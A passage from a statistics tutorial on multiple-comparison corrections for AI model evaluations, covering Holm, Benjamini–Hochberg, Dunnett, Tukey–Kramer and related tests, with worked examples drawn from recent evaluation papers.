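The false discovery rate is an average over many experiments, so the share of significant results that are false in any one experiment can be well above a 5% limit. If no conditions truly differ, for example, every significant result is false, and a procedure meets the limit by finding no significant results in at least 95% of experiments. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of models' preferences, explains 5% control as a guarantee that at most about 5% of a given number of significant results are expected to be false, which is too strong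 for any particular set of results.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, m, and compares every p-value with 0.05/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the correction works even if the tests aren't independent.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, also controls the family-wise error rate. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

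Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even though its thresholds rise. Suppose m₀ of the m comparisons have no true difference. Any comparisons declared significant before the first false positive have true differences, so there are at most m − m₀ of them. The threshold for the first false positive is therefore at most 0.05/m₀, and the chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below that is at most 5%.

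The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate. The developer sorts the p-values in the same way, finds the largest rank i for which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. All four are significant without a correction. The thresholds are:

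| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The p-value of 0.040 is below its own Holm threshold, but Holm doesn't declare it significant because the procedure stopped at 0.030. Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't stop at the first failure. With p-values of 0.020, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.045, it would declare all four significant because the largest is below its threshold, while Bonferroni and Holm would declare none. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Comparisons between all pairs of conditions don't strictly meet those requirements, so the 5% limit is only approximate for them.

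Holm's procedure rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects, and sometimes more, under the same assumptions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests seven rules for letting an automated evaluation decide cases without deferring. The largest p-value was 0.0397, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0071 for seven tests. That rule still passed under Holm's procedure, because the other six had already passed and the threshold for the last test is 0.05. The choice of correction changed which rule was selected. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is that it gives matching confidence intervals directly, so for four comparisons the developer calculates 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones.

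Benjamini–Hochberg can't correct for a flawed test. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing models for bias, planted effects in benchmark data and tested for them with a standard regression. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Bonferroni or Holm did, but a much larger share of the results it flagged was false. That share should stay near 5% when the p-values are valid, so the regression's p-values were probably too small before correction.

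### A corrected leaderboard

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader compares with 0.05. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by m. Holm multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

*evalci* applies Holm's correction to all 36 pairs of nine models, whose published accuracies range from 69.4% to 89.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard are not significant. These gaps are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, yet all three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The other 33 pairs have smaller p-values and are significant, so Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of the remaining three p-values by three, which gives 0.065. Multiplying the last two by two and one would give values below 0.065, but the correction raises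 both to 0.065 because it doesn't let a larger p-value end up with a smaller adjusted value.

Without a correction, all three gaps would be significant, since the published accuracies imply p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. *evalci* had to treat the scores as separate rather than paired samples because only the totals are public. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang found it typically does, all three gaps would still be significant after Holm's correction.

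### What a correction costs

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrects for comparing 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The correction raises the significance cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, which multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.11. Of the ten pairs that differed by 2% to 5%, four lacked enough questions before the correction and six lacked enough after it.

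The same calculation applies to the number of runs. With a spread of 1.5 points, a developer who wants to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power needs 9 runs per condition for a single comparison. She needs 14 per condition if she corrects for the six pairs among four conditions, and 19 if she corrects for the 45 pairs among ten. Because the number of conditions also grows, the total rises from 18 runs for two conditions to 56 for four and 190 for ten.

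When each condition has only a few runs, a correction can make significance impossible. An exact permutation test with four runs per condition can't give a p-value below 0.029, but Bonferroni and Holm both require the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.0083. Five runs per condition are just enough, because the lowest possible p-value is then 0.0079.

Some procedures recover part of the lost power. Arawjo simulated eleven ways of handling multiple p-values on small evaluations and recommends two that, like Holm's, go through the p-values in order. Shaffer's procedure rules out impossible combinations of equal pairs. If A and B truly differ, C can't be equal to both, so among four conditions at most three of the other five pairs can be equal. After the first significant result, the procedure therefore divides 0.05 by three, whereas Holm's divides it by five. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples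 the questions to measure how strongly the tests are correlated, and sets its cut-off from how large the largest test statistic gets by chance. Arawjo recommends it only for evaluations with at least 30 questions.

### Choosing the family

Every correction depends on which tests the developer counts, and she can nearly always defend more than one answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show how much can depend on it. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. Moving a formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question made one small model give in more often and another less often. The difference between these effects had a p-value of 0.0059, which they corrected with Holm's procedure in three families:

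| Family | Number of tests | Holm threshold for this result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All tests of the instruction's position | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
| Every comparison in the paper | 41 | 0.0021 | No |

Gupta and colleagues use the family of six. They argue that a correction should cover the separate claims a paper makes, without penalizing a hypothesis because someone also replicated it or ran control experiments. This is sensible, but once a researcher has seen her results, she could make a similar argument for whichever family keeps her finding significant. The correction protects against false positives only if she chooses the family before seeing any p-values.

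A workable rule is to put all the tests that could have supported the same claim into one family, including those a researcher ran but doesn't plan to report. If she would have announced success on any of six benchmarks, all six belong in the family. Checks on a result she has already established can form a separate family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them this way, with 16 tests for its main claims and 24 for robustness. Seven of the 16 were significant before Holm's correction and six after it. The test that lost significance was a negative control, included because it should show no effect.

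Recent papers group their tests into families differently. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 models by how efficiently their code runs on two sets of programming problems. It applies Holm's procedure within stated families, such as the 78 pairs of models compared on one measure. Another family is four correlations between how often a model's code is correct and how fast or energy-efficient it is. Their p-values were 0.005, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.18. Only the first remains significant after correction, because Holm's procedure stops when 0.03 exceeds the second threshold, 0.0167.

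The 5% limit applies within each family. Three measures on two sets of problems make six families of 78 pairs, and the chance of at least one false positive across all six could be as high as 30%. This matters when a reader picks out one surprising pair from all 468. The corrected tests can also miss large differences. Rua and colleagues call a model a tied leader if no other model beats it significantly. GPT-5.4 mini is a tied leader on one set of problems, although it had only a 31% chance of beating another model on speed. It solved 24 of 70 tasks, too few for the tests to separate it from the best model.

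*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a research agent with 20 other systems on six benchmarks. It describes a Holm correction across the six benchmarks, so each pair of systems is its own family of tests. If the agent were no different from any of the 20 systems, we would still expect about one of those families to contain a false positive. The correction therefore supports a claim about one chosen rival, but not that the agent beats all 20.

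In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to three models under Chilean names that signal gender or social status, in nine areas of life. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across areas, models and measures. They acknowledge this and ask readers to treat patterns across areas as descriptive. The warning matters because their main findings concern employment, the area with the largest effects. For example, they found that GPT-4o mini gave more helpful answers to people with high-status names, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. This would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the nine areas alone, which requires a p-value of about 0.0056 or less.

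Leaving tests uncorrected is acceptable if the paper says so, as *DUET* (2026) also does when it calls its uncorrected p-values exploratory. Readers can then apply a correction themselves, provided the paper reports all its tests, including the non-significant ones.

### Several models on the same questions

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired comparison from two models to any number. The score of model m on question i is

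sᵢₘ = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far model m lies above or below it, δᵢ is how easy question i is for all the models, and γᵢₘ is what remains. A repeated-measures analysis of variance tests whether all the αₘ are zero:

F = (mean square between models) / (residual mean square)

Each mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. With K models and n questions, the models have K − 1 degrees of freedom and the residual has (n − 1)(K − 1). Estimating δᵢ removes differences in question difficulty from the residual, just as subtracting one model's grade from the other's on each question does when there are two models. When K = 2, F equals the square of the paired t statistic.

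A simulation of four equally good models on 400 questions, repeated 2,000 times, gave these family-wise error rates:

| Method | At least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Six uncorrected paired tests | 0.192 |
| Six tests with Bonferroni | 0.042 |
| Analysis of variance (one test) | 0.052 |

The uncorrected rate is well below the 0.265 for independent tests because false positives tend to occur together. If model A happens to do well, it looks better than B, C and D at once, so three false positives fall in one experiment instead of three. Mandujano Reyes relates this to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but it would also happen without shared questions. The theoretical rate for four separate groups of runs is 0.203, which is within the simulation's margin of error.

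The real example compares six models of about seven billion parameters each on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

| Better model | Worse model | Difference | p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 points | under 0.001 | Significant |
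| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 points | 0.001 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 points | 0.003 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 points | 0.009 | Not significant |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 points | 0.010 | Not significant |

Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept all five differences, since the fifth-smallest p-value only needs to be below 0.0167. The last two don't meet the standard for a claim about all 15 pairs at once, which is a more accurate description than calling them indistinguishable from noise, as Mandujano Reyes does.

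Because the questions came from 14 subjects, Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed-effects model, which treats subjects and questions as random draws from a larger population. The first version included only subjects and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference, close to the unpaired value. Including subjects made little difference because every model had answered questions from every subject, so subject difficulty already cancelled out of the differences. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from the paired tests. In this version, the third pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

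A result that close to the threshold shouldn't depend on the choice of software. The mixed model uses one standard error for all 15 pairs, but the separate paired tests give standard errors from 1.13 points, for Yi-6B and its chat version, to 1.40. A shared standard error can therefore overstate the noise in the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version. Paired tests with Holm's correction avoid this because each pair has its own standard error.

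Adding questions would help more than any of these refinements. The published predictions cover all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, and using them all would reduce the standard errors to about 0.45 points.

### Whether an overall test has to come first

Mandujano Reyes recommends, as do many textbooks, running the analysis of variance first and comparing pairs only if it is significant. The analysis of variance is an overall, or omnibus, test of whether the conditions differ at all, and it does not identify which ones differ. For separate groups of runs, the usual version compares the variation between group means with the variation within groups. It assumes that the groups have equal spreads, but Welch's version does not.

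Developers sometimes run the pairwise tests without a correction once the overall test is significant, a procedure known as Fisher's least significant difference. This works if all the conditions are equal, because the overall test is then non-significant 95% of the time and the developer runs no pairwise tests. But suppose she has ten prompts, nine equally good and one broken. The broken prompt makes the overall test significant almost every time. She then compares the nine good prompts with each other at the 5% threshold, and finds at least one false difference about 57% of the time. With four prompts, one of them broken, the rate is 12%. In general, the procedure keeps the rate to 5% only with three conditions, because if one of them differs, at most one equal pair remains.

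Mandujano Reyes avoids this mistake by also correcting the pairwise tests. But that correction is enough by itself, so the overall test can only remove findings. Bonferroni and Holm limit false positives whether or not an overall test comes first. So does Tukey's procedure, which sets its cut-off by how far apart the highest and lowest sample means would fall by chance if the true means were equal. If the highest and lowest means do not differ significantly, no other pair can, so the procedure already includes an overall test.

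The two overall tests, Tukey's test and the F-test, can disagree. Suppose ten prompts have nine runs each, and the standard deviation within each prompt's runs is 1.5 points. Tukey's cut-off for the gap between two means is then about 2.3 points, and the cut-off for F is 2.0.

- One prompt is 1.25 points above the average, one is 1.25 below, and the other eight are exactly average. The largest gap is 2.5 points, which is significant, but F is only 1.4.
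- Five prompts are 0.75 points above the average and five are 0.75 below. F is 2.5, which is significant, but no gap exceeds 1.5 points.

In the first example, a developer who compared pairs of prompts only after a significant F-test would have missed the real gap between the best and worst prompts. In the second, the analysis of variance detects a pattern that no single pairwise comparison shows.

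That sensitivity to many small differences is the best reason to run an overall test when the question is whether the choice of prompt matters at all. Rua and colleagues use an overall test to check whether the choice of model matters, shuffling which model wrote which program. They found differences in memory use on one set of problems (p = 0.02) but not on the other (p = 0.09). *DEPART* (2026), which compares models' performance across five groups of languages, reports an overall test alongside corrected tests of all ten pairs. The pairwise tests show which groups differ, while the overall test shows only whether any do. Either result is worth reporting even if the other is not significant.

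### Several variants against one baseline

Often the developer only wants to know which of three new prompts beat the one she already uses. That takes three comparisons instead of the six possible among all four prompts, and correcting for all six would reduce statistical power unnecessarily.

Charles Dunnett published a test for this design in 1955. It calculates an ordinary t statistic for each variant,

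tᵢ = (x̄ᵢ − x̄₀) / ( s_p × √(1/nᵢ + 1/n₀) )

where x̄₀ and n₀ are the mean and number of runs of the baseline, and s_p is the square root of the variance pooled over all the groups. Every comparison uses the same baseline mean, so an unlucky set of baseline runs makes all the variants look better at once. With equal group sizes, the correlation between any two of the differences is 0.5. Dunnett's cut-off takes this into account, which makes it slightly lower than Bonferroni's.

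For a baseline and three variants with ten runs each and a spread of 1.5 points, the observed differences have to exceed these values:

| Method | Cut-off for t | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.03 | 1.36 points |
| Dunnett, three comparisons | 2.45 | 1.64 points |
| Bonferroni, three comparisons | 2.51 | 1.68 points |
| Tukey, all six pairs | 2.69 | 1.81 points |

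Most of the gain comes from making three comparisons instead of six. Dunnett's test has only a small advantage over Bonferroni, and Holm's procedure may detect more differences than Dunnett's test if several variants differ from the baseline, because its cut-off becomes less strict after each significant result.

Dunnett's test assumes independent, normally distributed scores with equal variances in all groups. If one variant is much less stable than the rest, separate Welch tests with Holm's correction are safer, because the pooled variance understates that variant's noise, as it does in Student's t-test. Welch tests with Holm's correction also don't need special software, although SciPy includes Dunnett's test as `scipy.stats.dunnett`.

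When the observations are questions instead of runs, paired tests with Holm's correction can also compare several conditions with one reference. *CARE* (2026) compares a system for online mental-health support with three general-purpose models this way, correcting for the three comparisons within each measure. The results only support claims about how the support system compares with each model. Neither this approach nor Dunnett's test shows which of the other conditions is best, so a developer who finds that two new prompts beat her old one can't conclude that the higher-scoring of the two is better.

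The baseline deserves more runs than any single variant because its mean enters every comparison. If there are k variants with n runs each and all spreads are equal, the variance of each difference is proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n. An extra baseline run improves all k comparisons, while giving every variant one more run costs k runs. For a fixed total, the best division is

n₀ / n = √k

With four variants, the baseline should get twice as many runs as each variant. Suppose the developer has 60 runs to divide and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. Twelve runs of each condition give each variant's difference from the baseline a standard error of 0.61 points. With 20 baseline runs and ten of each variant, the standard error falls to 0.58. The benefit grows with the number of variants. With nine variants and 120 runs, equal groups again give 0.61 points, but 30 baseline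 runs and ten of each variant give 0.55. Equal groups would need 150 runs to match that.

If the baseline's standard deviation differs from the variants', the best ratio of baseline runs to runs per variant is √k × s₀/s, where k is the number of variants, s₀ is the baseline's standard deviation and s is each variant's. So a very steady baseline may need no more runs than each variant.

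## Comparing every pair when group sizes differ

Dunnett's test only compares variants with a baseline. A developer who wants to know which conditions differ from each other has to compare every pair, often with groups of different sizes. An established condition usually has more runs than a new or expensive one, such as a fine-tuning recipe. Group sizes also differ because some runs fail. If a server outage stops some runs, the group only gets smaller. But if an agent's runs crash whenever it gets stuck, the remaining runs are the better ones, so their mean is too high, and changing the test won't correct it.

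Suppose she has run a coding agent with four prompts. Prompt A, the old one, has 20 runs. B and C have ten each. D makes the agent check its work at length, which is costly, so it has only six. Assume for now that all four prompts have the same true spread, which she estimates by pooling:

s² = Σ(nᵢ − 1)sᵢ² / (N − k)

nᵢ and sᵢ are the size and standard deviation of group i, N is the total number of runs and k is the number of conditions. With 46 runs and four prompts, the estimate has 42 degrees of freedom. In this example, s is 1.5 points.

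### Tukey's test with equal groups

John Tukey's test is easiest to follow with equal groups. Suppose all k conditions have the same true mean and n runs each. Their sample means still differ by chance, each with a standard error of s/√n. Take the gap between the highest and the lowest mean and divide it by that standard error:

q = (highest mean − lowest mean) / ( s / √n )

This ratio is the studentized range. When four prompts are equally good, it averages about 2, so the best and worst means are typically about two standard errors apart. With ten runs per prompt, it exceeds 3.81 in only 5% of such experiments. Under Tukey's test, two prompts therefore count as different if their means differ by at least 3.81 × 1.5 / √10 = 1.81 points, and the same cut-off applies to all six pairs.

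No two means can be further apart than the highest and lowest, so a false positive occurs somewhere in the family only if the studentized range exceeds 3.81. If all the conditions are equal, the family-wise error rate is exactly 5%. The Bonferroni correction is slightly stricter.

With 20, 10, 10 and 6 runs, the standard errors of the four means are 0.34, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.61 points, so there is no single s/√n to divide by. A smaller gap can also be stronger evidence than a wider one. The 1.6-point gap between A and B is 2.8 standard errors of the difference, while the 1.8-point gap between B and D is 2.3. *The GLM Procedure*, from the documentation for the statistics program SAS, explains that the exact cut-off requires an integral that simplifies when the groups are the same size but is generally intractable for all pairs of groups of unequal size.

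### The Tukey–Kramer change

Tukey in 1953 and Clyde Kramer in 1956 independently proposed keeping the cut-off q but giving each pair its own standard error. Two means differ significantly if their gap is at least

(q / √2) × s × √(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ)

The √2 is needed because q is measured in standard errors of one mean, while the rest of the formula is the standard error of a difference between two means. When the groups are the same size, the formula reduces to Tukey's original one.

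For four conditions and 42 degrees of freedom, q is 3.783. The standard error of the difference between A and D is 1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/6) = 0.698 points, so the smallest significant difference is 3.783 / √2 × 0.698 = 1.87 points.

Tukey conjectured that the family-wise error rate would stay at or below 5% for every combination of group sizes. Brown proved this for up to five conditions in *A Proof That Kramer's Multiple Comparison Procedure for Differences Between Treatment Means*. Hayter (1984) first proved it for any number of conditions in *A Proof of the Conjecture that the Tukey-Kramer Multiple Comparisons Procedure is Conservative*. "Conservative" means that the true error rate is never above the stated one. Like Tukey's original test, this guarantee assumes independent, normally distributed scores with equal spreads.

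### Hochberg's GT2 and Gabriel's test

In 1974, when the Tukey–Kramer procedure still had no general proof, Yosef Hochberg proposed a test that did have one. GT2 replaces the studentized range with the studentized maximum modulus. To get this, draw one independent value from a standard bell curve for each pair of conditions, take the largest one ignoring its sign, and divide by an estimate of the spread. The cut-off m is the value that this ratio exceeds 5% of the time. The smallest significant difference is

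m × s × √(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ)

Four prompts make six pairs, and with 42 degrees of freedom m is 2.754. For A and D the result is 2.754 × 0.698 = 1.92 points. GT2 treats the six differences as if they were independent. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because any three differences that link all four prompts determine the other three. GT2's cut-off of 2.754 is barely lower than Bonferroni's 2.77.

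K. Ruben Gabriel's test, from 1978, uses the same m with a different standard error:

m × s × ( 1/√(2nᵢ) + 1/√(2nⱼ) )

For A and D this is 2.754 × 1.5 × (1/√40 + 1/√12) = 1.85 points. The bracketed term equals √(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ) when the two groups are the same size and is smaller otherwise. The test therefore combines a cut-off that is too strict with a standard error that is too small. Gabriel expected the net effect to be conservative "unless the imbalance in sample sizes is very large".

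(SAS prints Gabriel's formula with the number of conditions, 4, where the number of pairs, 6, belongs. That would lower m to 2.60. With equal groups the test would then be more lenient than Tukey's, which already uses up the full 5%, and its error rate would be about 6%. It would also contradict SAS's own statement that Gabriel's test and GT2 are equivalent for equal groups.)

These are the smallest significant differences, in points, for all the pairs:

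| Pair | Runs | Tukey–Kramer | GT2 | Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, A and C | 20 and 10 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| A and D | 20 and 6 | 1.87 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| B and C | 10 and 10 | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| B and D, C and D | 10 and 6 | 2.07 | 2.13 | 2.12 |

If D scored 1.9 points above A, the difference would be significant by Tukey–Kramer and Gabriel but not by GT2. The group sizes matter more than the choice of test, though. If the developer had divided the same 46 runs as evenly as possible, a difference of about 1.7 points would have been enough for significance by Tukey–Kramer in every pair.

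### Gabriel for slightly unequal sizes, GT2 for very unequal ones?

For groups with unequal sizes but similar variances, many courses recommend Gabriel's test when the sizes differ slightly and GT2 when they differ a lot. Freeman (2020), in the University of Sheffield handout *Multiple testing including post hoc tests*, gives this advice, as do the University of Thessaly's slides, *Post hoc procedures*. IBM's *One-Way ANOVA Post Hoc Tests*, a help page for the statistics program SPSS, compares Gabriel's test only with GT2, describing Gabriel's as generally more powerful for unequal groups but possibly too lenient when the sizes vary greatly. A reader could easily conclude from these sources that there are no other options.

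The GT2 half of the rule is hard to defend now that Tukey–Kramer has a proof. Both tests use the same standard error, which GT2 multiplies by m and Tukey–Kramer by q/√2. These multipliers depend on the number of conditions and the degrees of freedom, but not on how the runs are divided among the conditions. With equal groups, q/√2 is exactly the cut-off needed and m is at least as large, so m is at least as large with unequal groups too. Any difference that is significant under GT2 is therefore also significant under Tukey–Kramer. In the example, GT2's intervals are 3% wider, and it would need about 6% more runs to match Tukey–Kramer's precision. SAS describes GT2 as "generally" less powerful for unequal groups, but the formulas show that it is never more powerful.

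Gabriel's test does worse than Tukey–Kramer in the situation where the courses recommend it. With four conditions and 42 degrees of freedom, it requires a larger difference than Tukey–Kramer until one group is about 2.7 times the size of the other. In the table, only A and D differ in size by that much. Beyond that ratio, Gabriel's test is more lenient than Tukey–Kramer, which has proven error control, and its own guarantee gets weaker as the ratio increases.

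In the example, Gabriel's test probably still keeps its error rate below 5%, because its cut-off is stricter than Tukey–Kramer's for five of the six pairs. But suppose the developer has 100 runs of a baseline and three runs of each of three variants. Gabriel's test then requires a difference of 2.19 standard errors between a variant and the baseline, compared with 2.61 for Tukey–Kramer. If all four conditions are equally good, Gabriel's test produces at least one false positive about 9% of the time.

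Stoline (1981), in *The Status of Multiple Comparisons*, compared Tukey–Kramer with nine other methods and recommended it for unequal groups with equal variances, largely because of Charles Dunnett's simulations. Hochberg himself described GT2 as less efficient in Hochberg, Weiss and Hart (1982), *On Graphical Procedures for Multiple Comparisons*.

One convenience of Gabriel's test is that its formula splits into one part for each group. The developer can therefore draw an interval of ± m × s / √(2n) around each mean, and two conditions differ significantly if their intervals don't overlap. As alternatives, Hochberg and colleagues derived four sets of intervals from Tukey–Kramer, two that are conservative by construction and two whose error rates stayed below the stated level in simulations.

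### The harmonic-mean shortcut

Some people keep Tukey's original formula for unequal groups and replace n with the harmonic mean of the group sizes:

ñ = k / Σ(1/nᵢ) = 4 / (1/20 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/6) = 9.6

This gives every pair the same cut-off, 3.783 × 1.5 / √9.6 = 1.83 points. The Tukey–Kramer cut-off is 1.55 for A and B and 2.07 for B and D, so the shortcut is too strict for the first pair and too lenient for the second. Compared with Tukey–Kramer, it makes it easier to declare a difference for the pairs with the least data.

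The error can be large. With three groups of 40 runs and two groups of five, the harmonic mean is 10.5. If the two small groups have the same true mean, the shortcut gives a false positive for that pair about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed for all ten pairs together.

Howell, in *Multiple Comparisons With Unequal Sample Sizes*, recommends the shortcut only when the sizes are nearly equal, and not when the variances differ. It saved people from calculating a separate standard error for each pair by hand, which hardly matters on a computer, but some software still uses it. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/TukeyKramer*, a help page for researchers at a Cambridge laboratory, links to a spreadsheet that uses the harmonic mean in its version of Tukey's test. The page also notes that MATLAB's `multcompare` uses Tukey–Kramer. A developer can check her own software by looking at the confidence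 intervals. If they all have the same width although the groups differ in size, the software has used a single value of n.

### A simulation that seems to favour GT2

A recent simulation appears to contradict the case for Tukey–Kramer. Juarros-Basterretxea, Aonso-Diego and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Tests in One-Way ANOVA*, compared ten pairwise tests on three groups with equal true means and normally distributed scores. They simulated 10,000 experiments at each of seven total sample sizes, from 30 to 3,000. When the spreads were equal and the group sizes were in the ratio 1:2:3, the reported error rates for Tukey's and Gabriel's tests were both between 5.3% and 6.3%. The researchers judged both tests too liberal and considered Bonferroni and GT2 generally accurate.

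Tukey's test can't exceed 5% here unless Hayter's proof is wrong, so the reported rates probably count every false positive. An experiment with two false positives would then count twice, whereas the family-wise error rate counts it once. Three uncorrected tests at the 5% threshold produce an average of 15 false positives per 100 experiments, but only about 12 of those experiments have any, because false positives tend to occur together. The study reports about 15% for uncorrected tests, which matches the first figure.

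The other tests fit this explanation too. The second column below gives the average reported rate across the seven sample sizes. The third gives the expected number of false positives per 100 experiments with large samples, calculated from each test's cut-off.

| Test | Average reported rate | Expected false positives per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.8% | 15.0 |
| Tukey–Kramer | 5.8% | 5.7 |
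| Gabriel | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| GT2 | 5.1% | 5.1 |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 5.0 |
| Scheffé | 4.4% | 4.3 |

(Scheffé's test also protects comparisons between combinations of groups, such as one prompt against the average of two others, so it is stricter than necessary for pairs. Freeman suggests it in place of Tukey's test when group sizes differ, but in the example it would require 2.03 points between A and D instead of 1.87.)

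On this reading, a test that averages exactly five false positives per 100 experiments has a family-wise error rate below 5%. Bonferroni and GT2 look accurate in the study because they are slightly too strict. Tukey–Kramer's average of 5.8 could still mean a family-wise rate of 5% or less.

The study's recommendations of different tests for different sample sizes are also unreliable. Juarros-Basterretxea and colleagues counted a test as accurate if its estimated error rate was between 4.75% and 5.25%. With 10,000 experiments, the standard error of a 5% rate is about 0.22 points, so a test with a true rate of exactly 5% would fall outside that range about a quarter of the time. All the tests ran on the same simulated data, so their estimated rates tended to be off in the same direction. Every test that assumes equal variances had a high rate at a total sample size of 150 and a low rate at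 300.

### Which test to use

When the conditions have equal spreads, Tukey–Kramer is the best default for comparing every pair, whatever the group sizes. Its confidence intervals hold for all the pairs together. If D scores 1.9 points above A, the interval is 1.9 ± 1.87, or about 0 to 3.8 points. Holm's procedure may find more differences when several are real, but it doesn't give such simple intervals.

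SAS can also estimate the exact cut-off for the actual group sizes by simulation. It simulates the test statistics for all the pairs many times with no true differences and records the largest one each time. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these largest statistics exceed. Apart from simulation error, it can't be stricter than the Tukey–Kramer cut-off.

In exploratory work, the developer can gain some power with the Hayter–Fisher procedure, which Ramsey and Ramsey recommend, according to the CBU statistics Wiki. She first runs an analysis of variance and stops if it isn't significant. If it is, she compares the pairs using the value of q for k − 1 conditions instead of k, because once one condition differs, at most k − 1 can be equal. For A and D, this lowers the smallest significant difference from 1.87 to 1.70 points, but she loses the simultaneous confidence intervals.

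All of this depends on the pooled variance. When Juarros-Basterretxea and colleagues gave three equal-sized groups spreads of 1, 5 and 10, the reported false-positive rate for Tukey's test rose to between 8% and 11%. When the largest group also had the largest spread, the rate fell to about 2%. They didn't simulate the smallest group having the largest spread, which produces too many false positives with Student's t-test. If prompt D's six runs also vary much more than the others, the developer should use a test that keeps the variances separate, such as Games–Howell.

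## Comparing every pair when spreads differ too

Tukey–Kramer allows for unequal group sizes but assumes that every condition has the same true spread. Evaluation scores often violate that assumption.

The spread of a model's scores depends on its accuracy. If a model attempts 500 independent questions of equal difficulty, its score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points at an accuracy of 50%, 1.3 points at 90% and 0.6 points at 98%. A change that improves accuracy a lot will therefore tend to make the scores steadier too. Of Ortin's two models, the one with the higher average on HumanEval also had the steadier scores, which fits this pattern.

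The other reason is that retraining adds noise that re-prompting doesn't. If evaluation noise is 1.0 point and different training seeds add 2.8 points, the total spread is √(1.0² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.0 points.

Unequal spreads are a problem in other fields too. Liu (2025), in *The Performance of Robust Procedures for Multiple Comparison Tests under Heteroscedasticity*, cites an analysis of 455 psychology studies, nearly a quarter of which had a largest variance more than three times the smallest. A variance ratio of 3 means the spreads differ by a factor of only about 1.7, whereas a fine-tune whose scores have three times the spread of a prompt's has nine times the variance.

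### Why a small, noisy group is the worst case

When all k groups are the same size, pooling understates the standard error of the difference between two conditions by a factor of at most √(k/2), which is 1.41 for four conditions. This is because the pooled variance is then the plain average of the k sample variances, and two conditions' variances can't add up to more than the total for all k.

This limit doesn't hold when group sizes are unequal, because six runs of an erratic condition have little weight in the pooled variance beside 40 runs of steady ones. Suppose the groups have 20, 10, 10 and 6 runs, and nearly all the variance is in the group of six. The standard error of the difference between the largest and smallest groups can then be too small by a factor of 2.5. This factor grows as the developer adds runs of the steady conditions.

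If the largest group is the noisiest, the test, like Student's t-test, misses real differences instead. This wastes runs but doesn't produce false claims.

### Four conditions, two opposite answers

Suppose the developer has collected these scores:

| Condition | Independent scores | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 evaluation runs | 62.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt A | 10 evaluation runs | 63.4 | 1.2 |
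| Prompt B | 10 evaluation runs | 62.6 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tune | 6 training seeds, evaluated once each | 64.5 | 3.0 |

For Tukey–Kramer she first pools the variances:

s² = (19 × 1.0² + 9 × 1.2² + 9 × 1.1² + 5 × 3.0²) / 42 = 87.85 / 42 = 2.09

so s is 1.45 points. She then calculates, for each pair,

q = difference / ( s × √( (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ) / 2 ) )

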